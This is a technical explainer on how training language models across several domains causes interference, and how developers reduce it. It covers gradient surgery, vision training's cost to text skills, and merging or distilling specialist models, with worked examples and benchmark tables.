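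The order of training made an even larger difference with three domains. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average score of 70.0%, while science, then mathematics, then logic gave 56.3%. Training on all three mixed together gave the best average, 71.9%, and avoided the risk of choosing a bad order. Mixing also seemed to improve logic, where the mixed model scored 95.4% and a model trained on logic alone scored 88.1%. But the logic-only model had scored 97.7% in checks during training, so the gain may come from how the researchers ran the final test.

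### Can a developer remove the conflict?

Gradient projection, also called gradient surgery, removes the part of one skill's gradient that would harm another. When the dot product of the two gradients is negative, the training program replaces gA with

gA′ = gA − (gA · gB / |gB|²) gB

In the example, gA · gB is −1 and |gB|², the squared length of gB, is (−1)² + 2² = 5. The new gradient is (3, 1) + 0.2 × (−1, 2) = (2.8, 1.4). A step using this gradient changes B's loss by −0.1 × (2.8 × (−1) + 1.4 × 2) = 0, so B no longer gets worse. A's loss still falls by 0.1 × (3 × 2.8 + 1 × 1.4) = 0.98, almost as much as the original 1.0.

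The program does the same for B, which gives gB′ = (−0.7, 2.1), and then adds the two new gradients. The sum, (2.1, 3.5), lowers A's loss by 0.98 and B's by 0.49, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 for plain mixing. Part of this improvement comes from the step being about 13% longer. With a step the same length as in plain mixing, A's loss would fall by 0.87 and B's by 0.43, so projection shifts some progress from the skill with the larger gradient to the one with the smaller. As before, the calculation is exact only for very small steps.

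A single dot product over all of a language model's weights can hide a conflict in one part of the network. Suppose gA and gB have a dot product of −1 in one part and +2 in another. The total is +1, so ordinary projection does nothing. Cai and colleagues' modular gradient surgery instead applies the test separately to each module, such as the attention weights of one layer. It would correct the conflict in the first part and leave the second unchanged. With a learning rate of 0.1, A's gradient would then lower B's loss by 0.2 instead of 0.1. The method adds negligible computation.

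The table shows average scores over mathematics, chat, instruction-following and general tests.

| Model and training domains | Plain mixing | Projection over the whole model | Modular projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics and chat | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics and chat | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction-following added | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

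With two domains, ordinary projection provided nearly all of the gain. The modular version added 0.7 points for Qwen and 0.1 for Llama, too little to show that it is better. With three domains, it added 2.3 points, which suggests that separating the modules may matter more as the number of skills grows.

For Qwen, modular projection raised the chat score from 38.0 to 50.6, above the 47.9 of the model trained only on chat. The mathematics score rose from 58.9 to 60.0, which closed about 40% of the gap to the model trained only on mathematics. But most of the chat gain came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 26.2 to 59.3. The other two chat tests improved by only 1.2 and 3.5 points, so it is less certain that the method improves conversation in general.

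### Where does the damage happen, and how can it be repaired?

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) looked for the source of the damage inside a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it with RL on programming, mathematics, general question answering and creative writing, in that order, then briefly on mathematics again.

| After training on | Programming | Mathematics | Question answering | Creative writing |
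|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50.7 | 66.5 | 60.5 | 81.4 |
| Question answering | 51.0 | 59.9 | 62.3 | 81.8 |
| Creative writing | 50.5 | 57.7 | 62.3 | 86.5 |
| Mathematics again, briefly | 51.1 | 66.0 | 62.5 | 86.0 |

The mathematics score fell 8.8 points during the last two stages, and the short return to mathematics training recovered nearly all of them while the other skills hardly changed. The quick recovery suggests that much of the mathematical skill had survived. The final average was 66.4, compared with 65.6 from training on all four domains together, but the difference is small and comes from single training runs.

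Ding and colleagues found that the gradients for mathematics and question answering looked unrelated over the whole network, with a cosine similarity close to zero. But the gradients consistently conflicted in some modules and agreed in others, and these effects cancelled out in the overall measure. Modular surgery is meant to handle this kind of cancellation.

Training on mathematics and training on question answering mostly changed different neurons, the small units inside each layer, but producing answers for both skills used many of the same neurons. Of the neurons that ranked in the most active 10% for at least one skill, about half did so for both. Training on question answering could therefore damage mathematics by changing neurons that mathematics relied on, even if mathematics training had hardly changed them.

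Some neurons did change a lot for both skills in a pair, but not always in the same direction. Training on programming and training on mathematics mostly changed them in the same direction, which fits the finding that programming training improved mathematics. Training on mathematics and training on question answering changed them in opposite directions in layers 3 to 6 but in similar directions in layers 14 to 21.

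Ding and colleagues tested this account by undoing some of the changes from question-answering training. They chose neurons that were active for both skills, had changed a lot and had moved in conflicting directions. Undoing the changes to 1.3% of the neurons recovered 20.4% of the loss in mathematics, while doing the same to an equal number of random neurons made mathematics slightly worse. Undoing the changes to a larger selection of 9.8%, which included attention weights, recovered 57.4% of the loss and lowered question answering by only 0.13 points. This is stronger evidence than the overlap between neurons, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

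Small changes can do this much damage because the loss is more sensitive in some directions than in others. Near a point where a skill has stopped improving, its gradient is close to zero, and the effect of a later change depends mainly on curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends:

change in loss ≈ ½ × curvature × distance²

Just after mathematics training, the curvature of the model's mathematics loss was about 4.5 to 7.4 times as high along the changes chosen for reversal as along random sets of changes of the same size. A move of the same length would therefore raise the loss proportionally more along the chosen changes. But the curvature varied during later training and was sometimes negative, so it explains only part of the damage.

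### Do the same effects appear in larger models?

The evidence on transfer comes from larger models than the evidence on interference. Huan and colleagues compared SFT models of two sizes from the same developers. For s1.1, the index for tasks that need little reasoning was −166 at 7 billion parameters and −37 at 32 billion. For OpenThinker2, it was −35 and −25. The larger models still got worse at these tasks, but by less for each gain in mathematics. A 32-billion-parameter RL model also had a slightly negative index, −6.8. Ren and colleagues saw late improvement on other skills in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

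The experiments that measure gradients, training order or repair use models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and most cover only two to five domains. Larger models may have more capacity to keep skills separate, but a commercial model also has to learn many more skills, which creates more chances for conflict.

Evidence from the largest models is mostly indirect. Gemini 2.5 Pro's May and June 2025 updates support opposite conclusions. DeepSeek and the developers of Solar Open 2 train separate specialists before combining them. They may do this to avoid interference between skills at that scale, or because separate teams can work at the same time and fix one skill without retraining the rest, or both.

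Controlled experiments use small models partly because training takes a lot of computing time. For the 4-billion-parameter model in *To Mix or To Merge*, the five single-domain RL runs and the mixed run took about 26,000 GPU hours in total. Testing every order of the five domains would take 120 sequential runs.

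## Does learning to see cost a model its text skills?

A vision-language model takes in images as well as text. Developers often build one from a finished language model, and several models built this way score about 10 points lower than a comparable text-only model on tests of following instructions or school mathematics. But when researchers train a model on text and images together from the start, without reducing the amount of text, average text scores hardly change.

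### How images enter a language model

An image passes through two smaller networks before it reaches the language model. The first, an image encoder, divides the image into small squares and represents each one as a list of numbers. The second, a connector, converts these lists into the form the language model uses for text tokens. The language model then processes the resulting visual tokens along with the words of the prompt.

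In most versions of Qwen3-VL, a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, the encoder has about 400 million parameters. The connector merges each block of four neighbouring squares into one visual token. The language model, which has up to 235 billion parameters, processes these tokens with the same weights it uses for text.

Mixture-of-experts models partly separate images and text. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B equal numbers of image squares and text tokens and recorded which experts processed them. They found that 462 experts handled almost only images, while text made up 60% to 65% of the work of another large group. If routing ignored the type of input, text would have made up about half of the work for most experts. The separation is incomplete because the second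 group also often processed images, and both kinds of token use the same attention layers.

### Adding images late or early

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team added vision to its existing Qwen3 language models. The team first trained only the connector, on 67 billion tokens, and left the language model unchanged. It then trained all the parts together on about 2 trillion tokens of text and image data, and finally on 100 billion tokens that included very long documents and videos. The alternative is to mix images into pretraining from early on, so that the model never spends a long period learning from text alone.

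Like any further training, late training on images can damage a model's text skills because it changes weights that already work well for text. Freezing the language model avoids this but limits how much the model can learn about images.

Captions can cause a separate problem, because a model that learns from captioned pictures practises writing short descriptions, which are unlike most other text. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compared a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other material. Adding video did little harm and improved the model's predictions on one collection of text. Adding captioned images from the MetaCLIP dataset gave the worst text predictions of any mixture. The researchers suspect that the captions did the damage, rather than the images.

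Image data can also replace text in the training mixture. The Qwen team raised the share of plain text during the second trillion tokens. It also weighted each example by the square root of its length, so a 900-token text had about three times the influence of a 100-token caption, instead of nine times.

Choosing image data with more language in it may not be enough to preserve a model's text skills. In *LinguDistill* (2026), researchers trained a very small vision model on only the eight most language-heavy sources in its training data. Compared with training on all the data, its scores on two text tests rose by less than 1%, and its score on science questions fell by 1.9%.

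### How much do text scores fall?

In *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) took the language models out of several vision models and tested them on text alone. The table shows how many points each one scored above or below a text-only model of the same generation and similar size.

| Vision model | Text-only model | Instructions (IFEval) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Science (GPQA Diamond) | Coding (MBPP) |
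|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | −9.6 | −14.3 | −9.8 | +14.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | −8.9 | −12.5 | −7.1 | +21.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | Qwen2 7B | −7.9 | −11.9 | −8.4 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Qwen3 8B | −5.4 | −2.1 | −1.9 | +7.6 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | Qwen3 8B | −1.8 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.4 |

Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed by no more than 3 points. The largest losses came on tests where a program checks for an exact answer format. For example, some vision models cut a required 1,200-word essay short, or wrote "My answer" where the required answer was "My answer is maybe". Of the 91 instruction prompts that only the text model passed in the Qwen2.5 comparison, 28 involved punctuation, mostly a ban on commas. The large coding gains may also reflect answer format more than programming skill.

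Most of the drops in instruction-following are too large to be noise. Out of 541 prompts, Qwen2.5-VL newly failed 91 and newly passed 39, a net drop of 9.6 points. With that many changes, chance could explain a drop of only about 4 points. InternVL3.5 newly failed 43 and newly passed 33, a difference that chance could explain.

Ordinary further training doesn't seem to explain the losses. Choi and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5 7B that its developers had trained further on long texts, without images. Its instruction score didn't change, and its mathematics score rose by 5.5 points. Its science score fell by 4.0 points, while the vision model's fell by 9.8. These comparisons don't show exactly how much of the loss came from training on images, because the vision models were not always trained directly from the text-only models they are compared with. Some of the difference may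 come from developers focusing less on text during post-training, in which case the vision models learned some text skills less well rather than forgetting them.

Choi and colleagues connect the losses to a feature called an attention sink. Each attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it draws on. Many heads put most of that weight on one early token, regardless of its content, so that little of it is scattered over irrelevant words. Training on images can weaken this habit. The researchers measure its strength before any vision training as

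S = median of ln(a / (1 − a))

where a is the share of a head's attention on the sink. Qwen3 8B has an S of 2.36, which means that a typical head puts about 91% of its attention there. For Qwen2.5 7B, S is 1.18 and the share about 76%. Across 17 pairs of models, a weaker sink went with a larger loss in instruction-following, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

This measure takes only seconds to calculate, so a developer could use it to choose a language model before adding vision. It is weaker evidence about what causes the loss of text skills. Thirteen of the 17 pairs came from the Qwen family, and in one training run of a 3-billion-parameter model, most of the loss in instruction-following came before the sink weakened. Instruction-following then partly recovered while the sink kept weakening.

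### Qwen's text-only and vision models

The Qwen team's own results are better. The next table shows the differences in points between three sizes of Qwen3-VL and the text-only models the team updated in July 2025. All are versions that answer without long reasoning.

| Test | 4B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | −2.5 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| GPQA (science) | −6.1 | 0.0 | −3.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | −0.8 | +8.0 | +4.4 |
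| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | +2.8 | −0.6 | +2.5 |
| IFEval (instructions) | −1.1 | +1.1 | −0.9 |
| Arena-Hard v2 (open-ended chat) | −13.0 | −10.5 | −1.8 |
| Creative Writing v3 | −11.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| Average of all 17 tests | −2.9 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

The average loss is small, especially in the two larger models, but in the smallest one, chat and creative writing worsened much more than programming. In the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*'s tables, the 235-billion-parameter vision model scored lower than its July 2025 text-only counterpart on 12 of 17 tests, and the reasoning version scored lower than its counterpart on 19 of 22. The reasoning scores fell from 83.9% to 77.4% on a mathematics competition and from 74.1% to 70.1% on LiveCodeBench. The report says that its largest model beats its text-only counterpart on most language tests, but these results don't support that for the July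 2025 models.

The apparent effect of vision training depends heavily on which text model is used as the baseline. The 30-billion-parameter vision model scored 69.3% on AIME, compared with 21.6% for the original text-only Qwen3 of that size and 61.3% for the July update. Most of the apparent 48-point gain over the original therefore did not come from vision training. For the 2-, 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, the Qwen team compares only with the older text models, which could hide a loss in text skills.

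The two sets of test results also differ for Qwen3-VL 8B. The Qwen team reports that it scored 0.7 points higher than the text-only model on IFEval, while Choi and colleagues found that it scored 5.4 points lower. Both report about 83% for the text-only model, so the difference is in the vision model's score. Different settings, or the removal of the language model from the rest of the system, may explain it.

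Qwen3-Omni, which also processes sound, had similarly small losses. According to the *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025), the 30-billion-parameter version scored 86.6% on a general knowledge test and 69.6% on GPQA, compared with 89.3% and 70.4% for the text-only model of the same size.

### Kimi K2.5

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, trained Kimi K2.5 on text and images together for much longer. *Kimi K2.5* (February 2026) describes a model with about a trillion parameters that uses 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot first trained the image encoder on about a trillion tokens. It then trained the encoder and the language model together on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and image data, and followed this with a shorter stage on long documents and videos.

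Moonshot tested when to introduce images. Every model received the same total amounts of text and image data, with images making up 10% of the total, so a model that received images later received more of them at a time.

| Images begin | Share of images from then on | Text knowledge | Text reasoning | Coding | Image knowledge | Image reasoning | Reading text in images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
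| At the start | 10% | 45.5 | 58.5 | 24.8 | 25.8 | 43.8 | 65.7 |
| After half of training | 20% | 43.9 | 58.6 | 24.0 | 25.0 | 40.7 | 64.1 |
| After 80% of training | 50% | 43.1 | 57.8 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 39.0 | 61.5 |

Including images from the start gave the best result on everything except text reasoning, where the difference was only 0.1 points. In the two models that received images later, text scores fell when the images arrived and then gradually recovered. Moonshot thinks the sudden change in the data disrupted what the models had learned about language. With images from the start, text scores rose more steadily.

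The test shows that the timing of image training matters, but it included no model trained without images, so it can't rule out that learning to see worsens text skills. Text scores also differed by only 0.7 to 2.4 points between introducing images at the start and introducing them late, and Moonshot gives no estimate of the noise.

Moonshot calls Kimi K2.5 natively multimodal, but it built the model from a nearly finished version of Kimi K2, a text model whose pretraining covered 15 trillion tokens. Moonshot therefore added images about halfway through the combined training, as in the second row of the table. The model then trained on another 15 trillion tokens, during which it could recover from any disruption.

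In post-training, Moonshot used only text for SFT. The model learned to work on images by writing Python code, for example to count objects or measure their size. In preliminary experiments, adding examples with images gave much worse results on visual tasks, perhaps because Moonshot had too few good examples of this kind. But with text-only SFT, the model sometimes ignored the image.

Moonshot then used RL on tasks that the model couldn't solve without looking, such as counting objects, reading charts and answering science questions about diagrams. This improved its image scores and also raised its scores on three text tests:

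- MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%.
- GPQA Diamond rose from 84.3% to 86.4%.
- LongBench v2, which uses long documents, rose from 56.7% to 58.9%.

The MMLU-Pro result is the most reliable because that test has about 12,000 questions, while the gain on GPQA Diamond is about four questions. Moonshot suggests that practice with charts and counting made the model better at extracting structured information from text. But it didn't compare this with the same amount of RL on text alone, which might have helped as much or more. The results are good evidence that visual RL did no harm on these tests, but weaker evidence that the images caused the improvement.

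Moonshot then grouped its RL training by ability, such as coding or reasoning, and used text and image tasks together within each group. The finished model, Kimi K2.5, beat K2 Thinking, the company's earlier text-only reasoning model, on all seven text tests in a direct comparison. On LiveCodeBench, for example, it scored 85.0% against 82.6%. Kimi K2.5 had also received much more pretraining, with more code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vision. It does show that a vision model can replace a strong text model without scoring lower on these tests.

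### What happens when the amount of text stays the same?

Experiments that train small models from scratch can better isolate the effect of images. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) compares models of six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion parameters. Every model was trained on 250 billion tokens of text, and some were also trained on up to 75 billion tokens of image and text data. At every size, average scores on 16 text tests were about the same with and without the extra data. The models trained on images did better on written questions about space, such as where objects are relative to each other.

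*More Than Seeing* (2026) compared training runs that differed only in whether they included visual content. Average scores across 15 text tests were again nearly equal, and the models trained with images scored slightly higher in coding and common sense.

Both experiments added images without removing any text. A developer who can train on only 250 billion tokens in total would have to cut some text to make room for images. The model could then lose text skill because it trained on less text, even if the two kinds of data never conflict.

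### Can training in reasoning weaken perception?

The reverse can also happen. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL 7B lost a lot of its earlier ability when trained further on reasoning tasks alone, especially on tasks that need little reasoning. Mixing in general data helped preserve those skills.

Qwen3-VL shows a related trade-off. The Qwen team released each size in two versions, one that reasons at length and one that answers more directly. OCRBench is scored out of 1,000.

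| Test | 8B, direct | 8B, reasoning | 235B, direct | 235B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 896 | 819 | 920 | 875 |
| ODinW-13 (locating objects) | 44.7 | 39.8 | 48.6 | 43.2 |
| BLINK (visual perception) | 69.1 | 64.7 | 70.7 | 67.1 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.9 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 74.6 |

The reasoning versions are much better at mathematics but worse at reading text and finding objects. The long reasoning itself may get in the way, so this doesn't prove that reasoning training destroyed their perception. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) found that as models reason for longer, they use the image less and can fail simple visual questions. This "visual forgetting", as the paper calls it, happens within a single answer, without any change to the weights, so a shorter answer could bring the skill back.

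RL can also improve perception too little. If a model misreads a 6 in a diagram as an 8 and then does the arithmetic correctly, its final answer is wrong, and the reward doesn't show which step caused the error. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) found that this happens because such rewards depend more on reasoning than on perception. Adding a reward for perception helped a 2-billion-parameter model do better on mathematics problems whose information is mostly or entirely in the picture.

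But text training doesn't always harm perception. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) tested models on the perception needed for geometry problems. SFT on text alone and RL both improved it, but SFT on text and images did not. Part of the gain came from models learning to recheck their work and correct an initial misreading. Moonshot's success with text-only SFT is consistent with this result. Reasoning seems to help when a model uses it to recheck the image, and to hurt when the model relies on its written reasoning instead of the image.

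### Training method, model size and the cost of vision

The losses depend heavily on how developers add vision. Choi and colleagues compared three vision models, all nearly the same size, with the text-only Qwen2.5 7B. The vision models' instruction scores were 8.9, 9.6 and 17.9 points lower. The choice of language model matters too, since three vision models compared with Qwen3 8B lost only 1.8 to 5.4 points.

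Larger models often lose less of their text skills when vision is added late. In the InternVL3 family, the loss in instruction-following was 12.2 points at 2 billion parameters, 8.9 at 8 billion and 5.2 at 14 billion. In the Ovis2 family, it fell from 17.9 points at 8 billion to 6.7 at 34 billion. But Qwen3-VL lost about 5 points at 2, 4 and 8 billion, and the 30-billion-parameter version gained 1.7.

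Even the 71-million-parameter model trained from scratch on both kinds of data kept its average text score, so small size alone doesn't guarantee a loss. A model that small has few advanced skills to lose, so the result may not carry over to difficult coding or mathematics. Still, the evidence suggests that method matters more than size, and that larger size mainly makes late training less harmful.

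Even with a good method, adding vision costs money. Moonshot's joint training ran at 90% of the efficiency of text-only training, so a run that would take 90 days on text alone would take 100 with images. Developers also have to collect and clean the images. The Qwen team prepared tens of millions of examples just to train its models to read text in pictures.

These drawbacks, along with small losses like those in Qwen's largest model, give developers a reason to keep releasing text-only models for customers who send only text or code. Moonshot, however, has kept vision in its main model. Kimi (2026), the company's product site, describes the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 as a model with native vision that checks screenshots while it writes software. A text-only model couldn't check those screenshots, even if it scored a point or two higher on a written coding test.

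## How are several specialists combined into one model?

A developer can train one specialist per skill and then build a single model that has all of them. The simplest way is weight merging, which needs only arithmetic on the specialists' weights. In offline distillation, the specialists write answers and the new model learns from those answers by SFT. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the new model writes the answers, and the specialist for each domain supplies the target probabilities for every token. Several of the largest open-weight models of 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3, rely on this last method.

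### Why train the specialists separately?

Different skills need different kinds of RL. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem almost instantly, but a model learning to repair software has to edit files and run tests on an isolated computer, often over dozens of turns. Creative writing needs a scorer that follows written criteria, and a search agent needs web pages to search. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 32,768 tokens for a mathematics problem, and up to 65,536 tokens and 50 turns for a software task.

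In mixed RL, all these tasks share one run, with one learning rate and one schedule. With separate runs, each team can choose its own rewards, settings and even algorithm, and the teams can work at the same time. Developers often have to restart RL because training has become unstable or a setting was wrong. With separate runs, they can restart the coding specialist without losing progress on mathematics, whereas restarting a mixed run sends every skill back to the beginning.

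Specialists can cover parts of a single subject or differ in how much they reason. The *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that combines specialists for software engineering, web development, command-line work, web search and general tasks. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning. Each had its own length limit and penalty for long answers, which would be hard to arrange in a single training run.

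Separate training avoids interference between skills, but a specialist also loses any benefit from training on the other domains. In an experiment described earlier, a model trained on five domains together used tools slightly better than the tool-use specialist. The developer also needs an extra stage to combine the specialists, and the combined model can lose some of their skill.

The specialists usually share a starting point, which matters for both weight merging and distillation. Ma and colleagues trained one model on all the domains with SFT, then made a copy for each domain and trained the copies with RL. DeepSeek's specialists shared only a base model.

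### Weight merging

The simplest merge is an average. If θ₁ to θ_N are the weights of N specialists, each weight of the merged model is

θ_merged = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

Averaging the specialists' weights only makes sense if the specialists have the same architecture and descend from the same model. Two networks trained from different random starts can store the same skill in different places, so averaging their weights would mix unrelated numbers.

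Averaging the specialists' weights shrinks any change that occurred in only one of them. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the starting model and mathematics training raises it to 1.6, while it stays at 1.0 in the coding and writing specialists. The average is 1.2, so the merged model keeps a third of the change, and with ten specialists it would keep a tenth.

Task arithmetic gives the developer control over this. It first subtracts the starting weights θ₀ from each specialist's weights, which leaves a task vector τ, a list of everything that the specialist's training changed. It then adds the task vectors to the starting model:

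τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

With λ = 1/N, this is the same as averaging. With λ = 1, the weight in the example keeps its full change and ends at 1.6. But if all three specialists had raised it to 1.6, λ = 1 would add 0.6 three times and give 2.8, well above the 1.6 that each had learned. The developer therefore has to try several values of λ and test each merged model.

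No value of λ can resolve a sign conflict, in which two specialists' training moves the same weight in opposite directions. If mathematics training raises a weight from 1.0 to 1.5 and coding training lowers it from 1.0 to 0.6, the changes of +0.5 and −0.4 nearly cancel, and with λ = 1 the merged weight is 1.1. Ding and colleagues found that training on mathematics and training on question answering moved some of the same neurons in opposite directions.

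One remedy, TIES-Merging, first discards each specialist's smallest changes. For every remaining weight, it picks the direction with the larger total change and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, the weight would become 1.5. This keeps the full mathematics change but drops the coding change, which makes the merged model worse at coding if the coding specialist depended on it.

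Merging takes very little computing because it involves no training, so a developer can try many combinations in a day. But the formulas don't measure what the merged model does. A network's output isn't a simple sum of its weights, so two changes that work separately may not work together. Ma and colleagues found that task arithmetic preserved much more of the specialists' skill than averaging did, but unevenly across domains.

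A merged model can still be a useful starting point for further training. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small document-reading model that began as a merged model and then learned from five specialists by distillation. The specialists had 4 billion parameters each and the small model had 0.8 billion, so the developers could not have merged the specialists directly into it.

### Training on the specialists' answers

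In offline distillation, each specialist answers a large set of prompts in its own domain, and a student model trains on all the answers by SFT. This requires no arithmetic on weights. The student needs only the text, so the specialists can differ from it in size and architecture. The developer can also check the answers, discard the bad ones and reuse the rest for later models. Ma and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4, as an example of this approach.

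The weakness is that every training example shows how to continue from text written by a specialist. If the student makes a sign error on the third line while solving an equation, the specialist's fourth line doesn't show it what to write next, because the specialist's solution has no such error. A student that has only seen solutions without errors has had little practice at noticing a mistake and going back to fix it.

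This mismatch, known as exposure bias, gets worse as answers get longer. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) cites a result from research on imitation learning. If the student makes an error with probability ε at each step, the total error over T steps can grow in proportion to ε × T². For example, a student that has a 0.1% chance of a first mistake at each token and never recovers will get about 5 tokens wrong on average in a 100-token answer. In a 200-token answer, it will get about 19 wrong, nearly four times as many. If it always recovered at the next token, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

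That is a worst case, and reasoning models do sometimes correct themselves. Answers from specialists trained with RL may also include corrections of the specialists' own mistakes, but the student is likely to make different ones. An agent that takes hundreds of steps to complete a task has many chances to reach a situation that its training examples never covered.

### One step of multi-teacher on-policy distillation

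On-policy distillation gives the student guidance on its own text, including its mistakes. With several teachers, the main addition is a rule that sends each answer to the right one. Ma and colleagues start the student from the same SFT model that their specialists came from, and keep the specialists' weights fixed. Each training step then runs as follows:

1. The training program draws a batch of prompts, each labelled with its domain. Ma and colleagues used 2,048 prompts at a time, about 35% of them in mathematics, 35% in instruction-following and 30% in software engineering.
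2. The student writes one answer to each prompt, and the program records the probabilities it gave to the tokens.
3. The program sends each answer to the teacher for that domain. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's answer and computes, at every position, how probable it would have made each possible next token.
4. The program compares the two sets of probabilities, token by token.
5. It adjusts the student's weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The next batch of answers comes from the updated student.

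The third step is fast because a model can process all the positions of a finished text at once, but has to generate an answer one token at a time. The domain labels are needed only in training. The finished model receives ordinary prompts and runs without the teachers.

The quantity that training reduces is the reverse KL divergence:

loss = average over prompts and answers of (1 / |y|) × Σₜ Σᵥ S(v) × ln(S(v) / T(v))

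Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, t runs over its positions, and v runs over all possible next tokens. S(v) and T(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher assign to v after the same prompt and earlier tokens.

Computing this sum for every possible token is expensive. A cheaper version looks only at the token yₜ that the student actually wrote, and gives it the signal

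Aₜ = ln(T(yₜ) / S(yₜ))

Suppose the student is working out the speed of a train that covers 120 kilometres in 2 hours, and has written "the speed is". The table shows the possible next tokens.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Signal if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.8 | ln(0.8 / 0.5) = +0.47 |
| 240 | 0.4 | 0.1 | ln(0.1 / 0.4) = −1.39 |
| about | 0.1 | 0.1 | ln(0.1 / 0.1) = 0 |

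If the student writes "60", the positive signal makes that token more probable next time, and if it writes "240", having multiplied instead of divided, the negative signal makes that token less probable. The student writes "60" 50% of the time and "240" 40% of the time, so the average signal is 0.5 × 0.47 − 0.4 × 1.39, or about −0.32. This matches the full reverse KL at this position, +0.32, with the sign reversed. The sampled signal is therefore correct on average, but any single sample may be far from the average.

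The signal replaces the advantage in RL, so developers can reuse their RL software with little change. In the RL described earlier, every token of an answer shares one advantage, which depends on the final score. With this method, a 1,000-token answer gets 1,000 separate signals, and the student can learn even from prompts it always fails. One answer per prompt is also enough, while Ma and colleagues' RL runs used eight.

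Very large signals can make training unstable. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it one in a million, the signal is about −13. Ma and colleagues limit the signal to between −5 and +5. A signal of −5 means the teacher's probability is about 150 times lower than the student's.

The direction of the KL divergence affects what a student learns when it can't copy the teacher exactly. For example, a teacher might solve a type of problem by algebra half the time and with a diagram the other half. Forward KL, which weights by the teacher's probabilities, pushes the student to cover both methods, and a small student may end up with a poor mixture. Reverse KL mainly penalises text that the teacher would be unlikely to write, so the student can learn one method well but may lose the other.

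### How many tokens should training compare?

The single-token signal can penalize a bad token without identifying a better one. Song and Zheng explain that when training lowers one token's score, it raises the others in proportion to the probability the student already gives them. A token that the teacher prefers but the student gives a probability of 0.1% therefore gains almost nothing. The student would also write that token only about once in 1,000 attempts, so the token would seldom receive a positive signal.

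Comparing several tokens at each position reduces this problem. In the top-k version, the teacher returns the probabilities of its k most likely tokens, and the loss at each position is

Σ over the top k tokens of [S(v) × ln(S(v) / T(v)) − S(v) + T(v)]

The last two terms correct an error that leaving out the other tokens would cause. Without these terms, the loss for each token would be lowest when S(v) is about 37% of T(v). For a token with a teacher probability of 0.8, training would push the student's probability towards 0.29, and the remaining probability could move to tokens outside the list. With them, the loss is lowest when S(v) equals T(v).

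*M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026) uses the same formula to combine three teachers for reasoning about text and images. It also caps the loss at each token, and it ignores answers that hit the length limit so that the student doesn't learn from text that stops in the middle.

Developers disagree about how much the extra tokens help. Ma and colleagues got about the same results with k = 64 as with the single-token signal. OvisOCR3's developers found top-k better overall, especially for reading documents. DeepSeek found that noise in the single-token signal often made training unstable, so it compares all of the more than 100,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

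How much the student differs from its teachers may explain some of this. Ma and colleagues' teachers differed from the student only by a period of RL, so the student already assigned reasonable probability to the tokens the teachers preferred. OvisOCR3's student was a fifth the size of its teachers, and DeepSeek's specialists went through separate SFT. Nobody has tested this explanation across the three systems.

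### Teachers close to the student

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a better student. Ma and colleagues replaced their 30-billion-parameter mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that was better at mathematics, and the student became worse at mathematics. At the start of training, the student's divergence from the larger teacher was about 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 from the original teacher.

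With the larger teacher, most of what the student wrote received negative signals. Its answers became less varied, and its accuracy fell steadily. The top-k version did even worse, breaking down completely after about 18 steps. The experiment covers one subject and one pair of models, and OvisOCR3 shows that a small student can learn from larger teachers. But the result gives developers a good reason to train their own specialists from the student's starting point instead of using the best available model as the teacher.

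On-policy distillation trains the student on text it wrote itself, so it can learn how to continue after its own mistakes. But even a closely related teacher can give poor guidance at those points. The teacher's probabilities show how it would continue the text, and a specialist that rarely makes a certain error has had little training in continuing after it.

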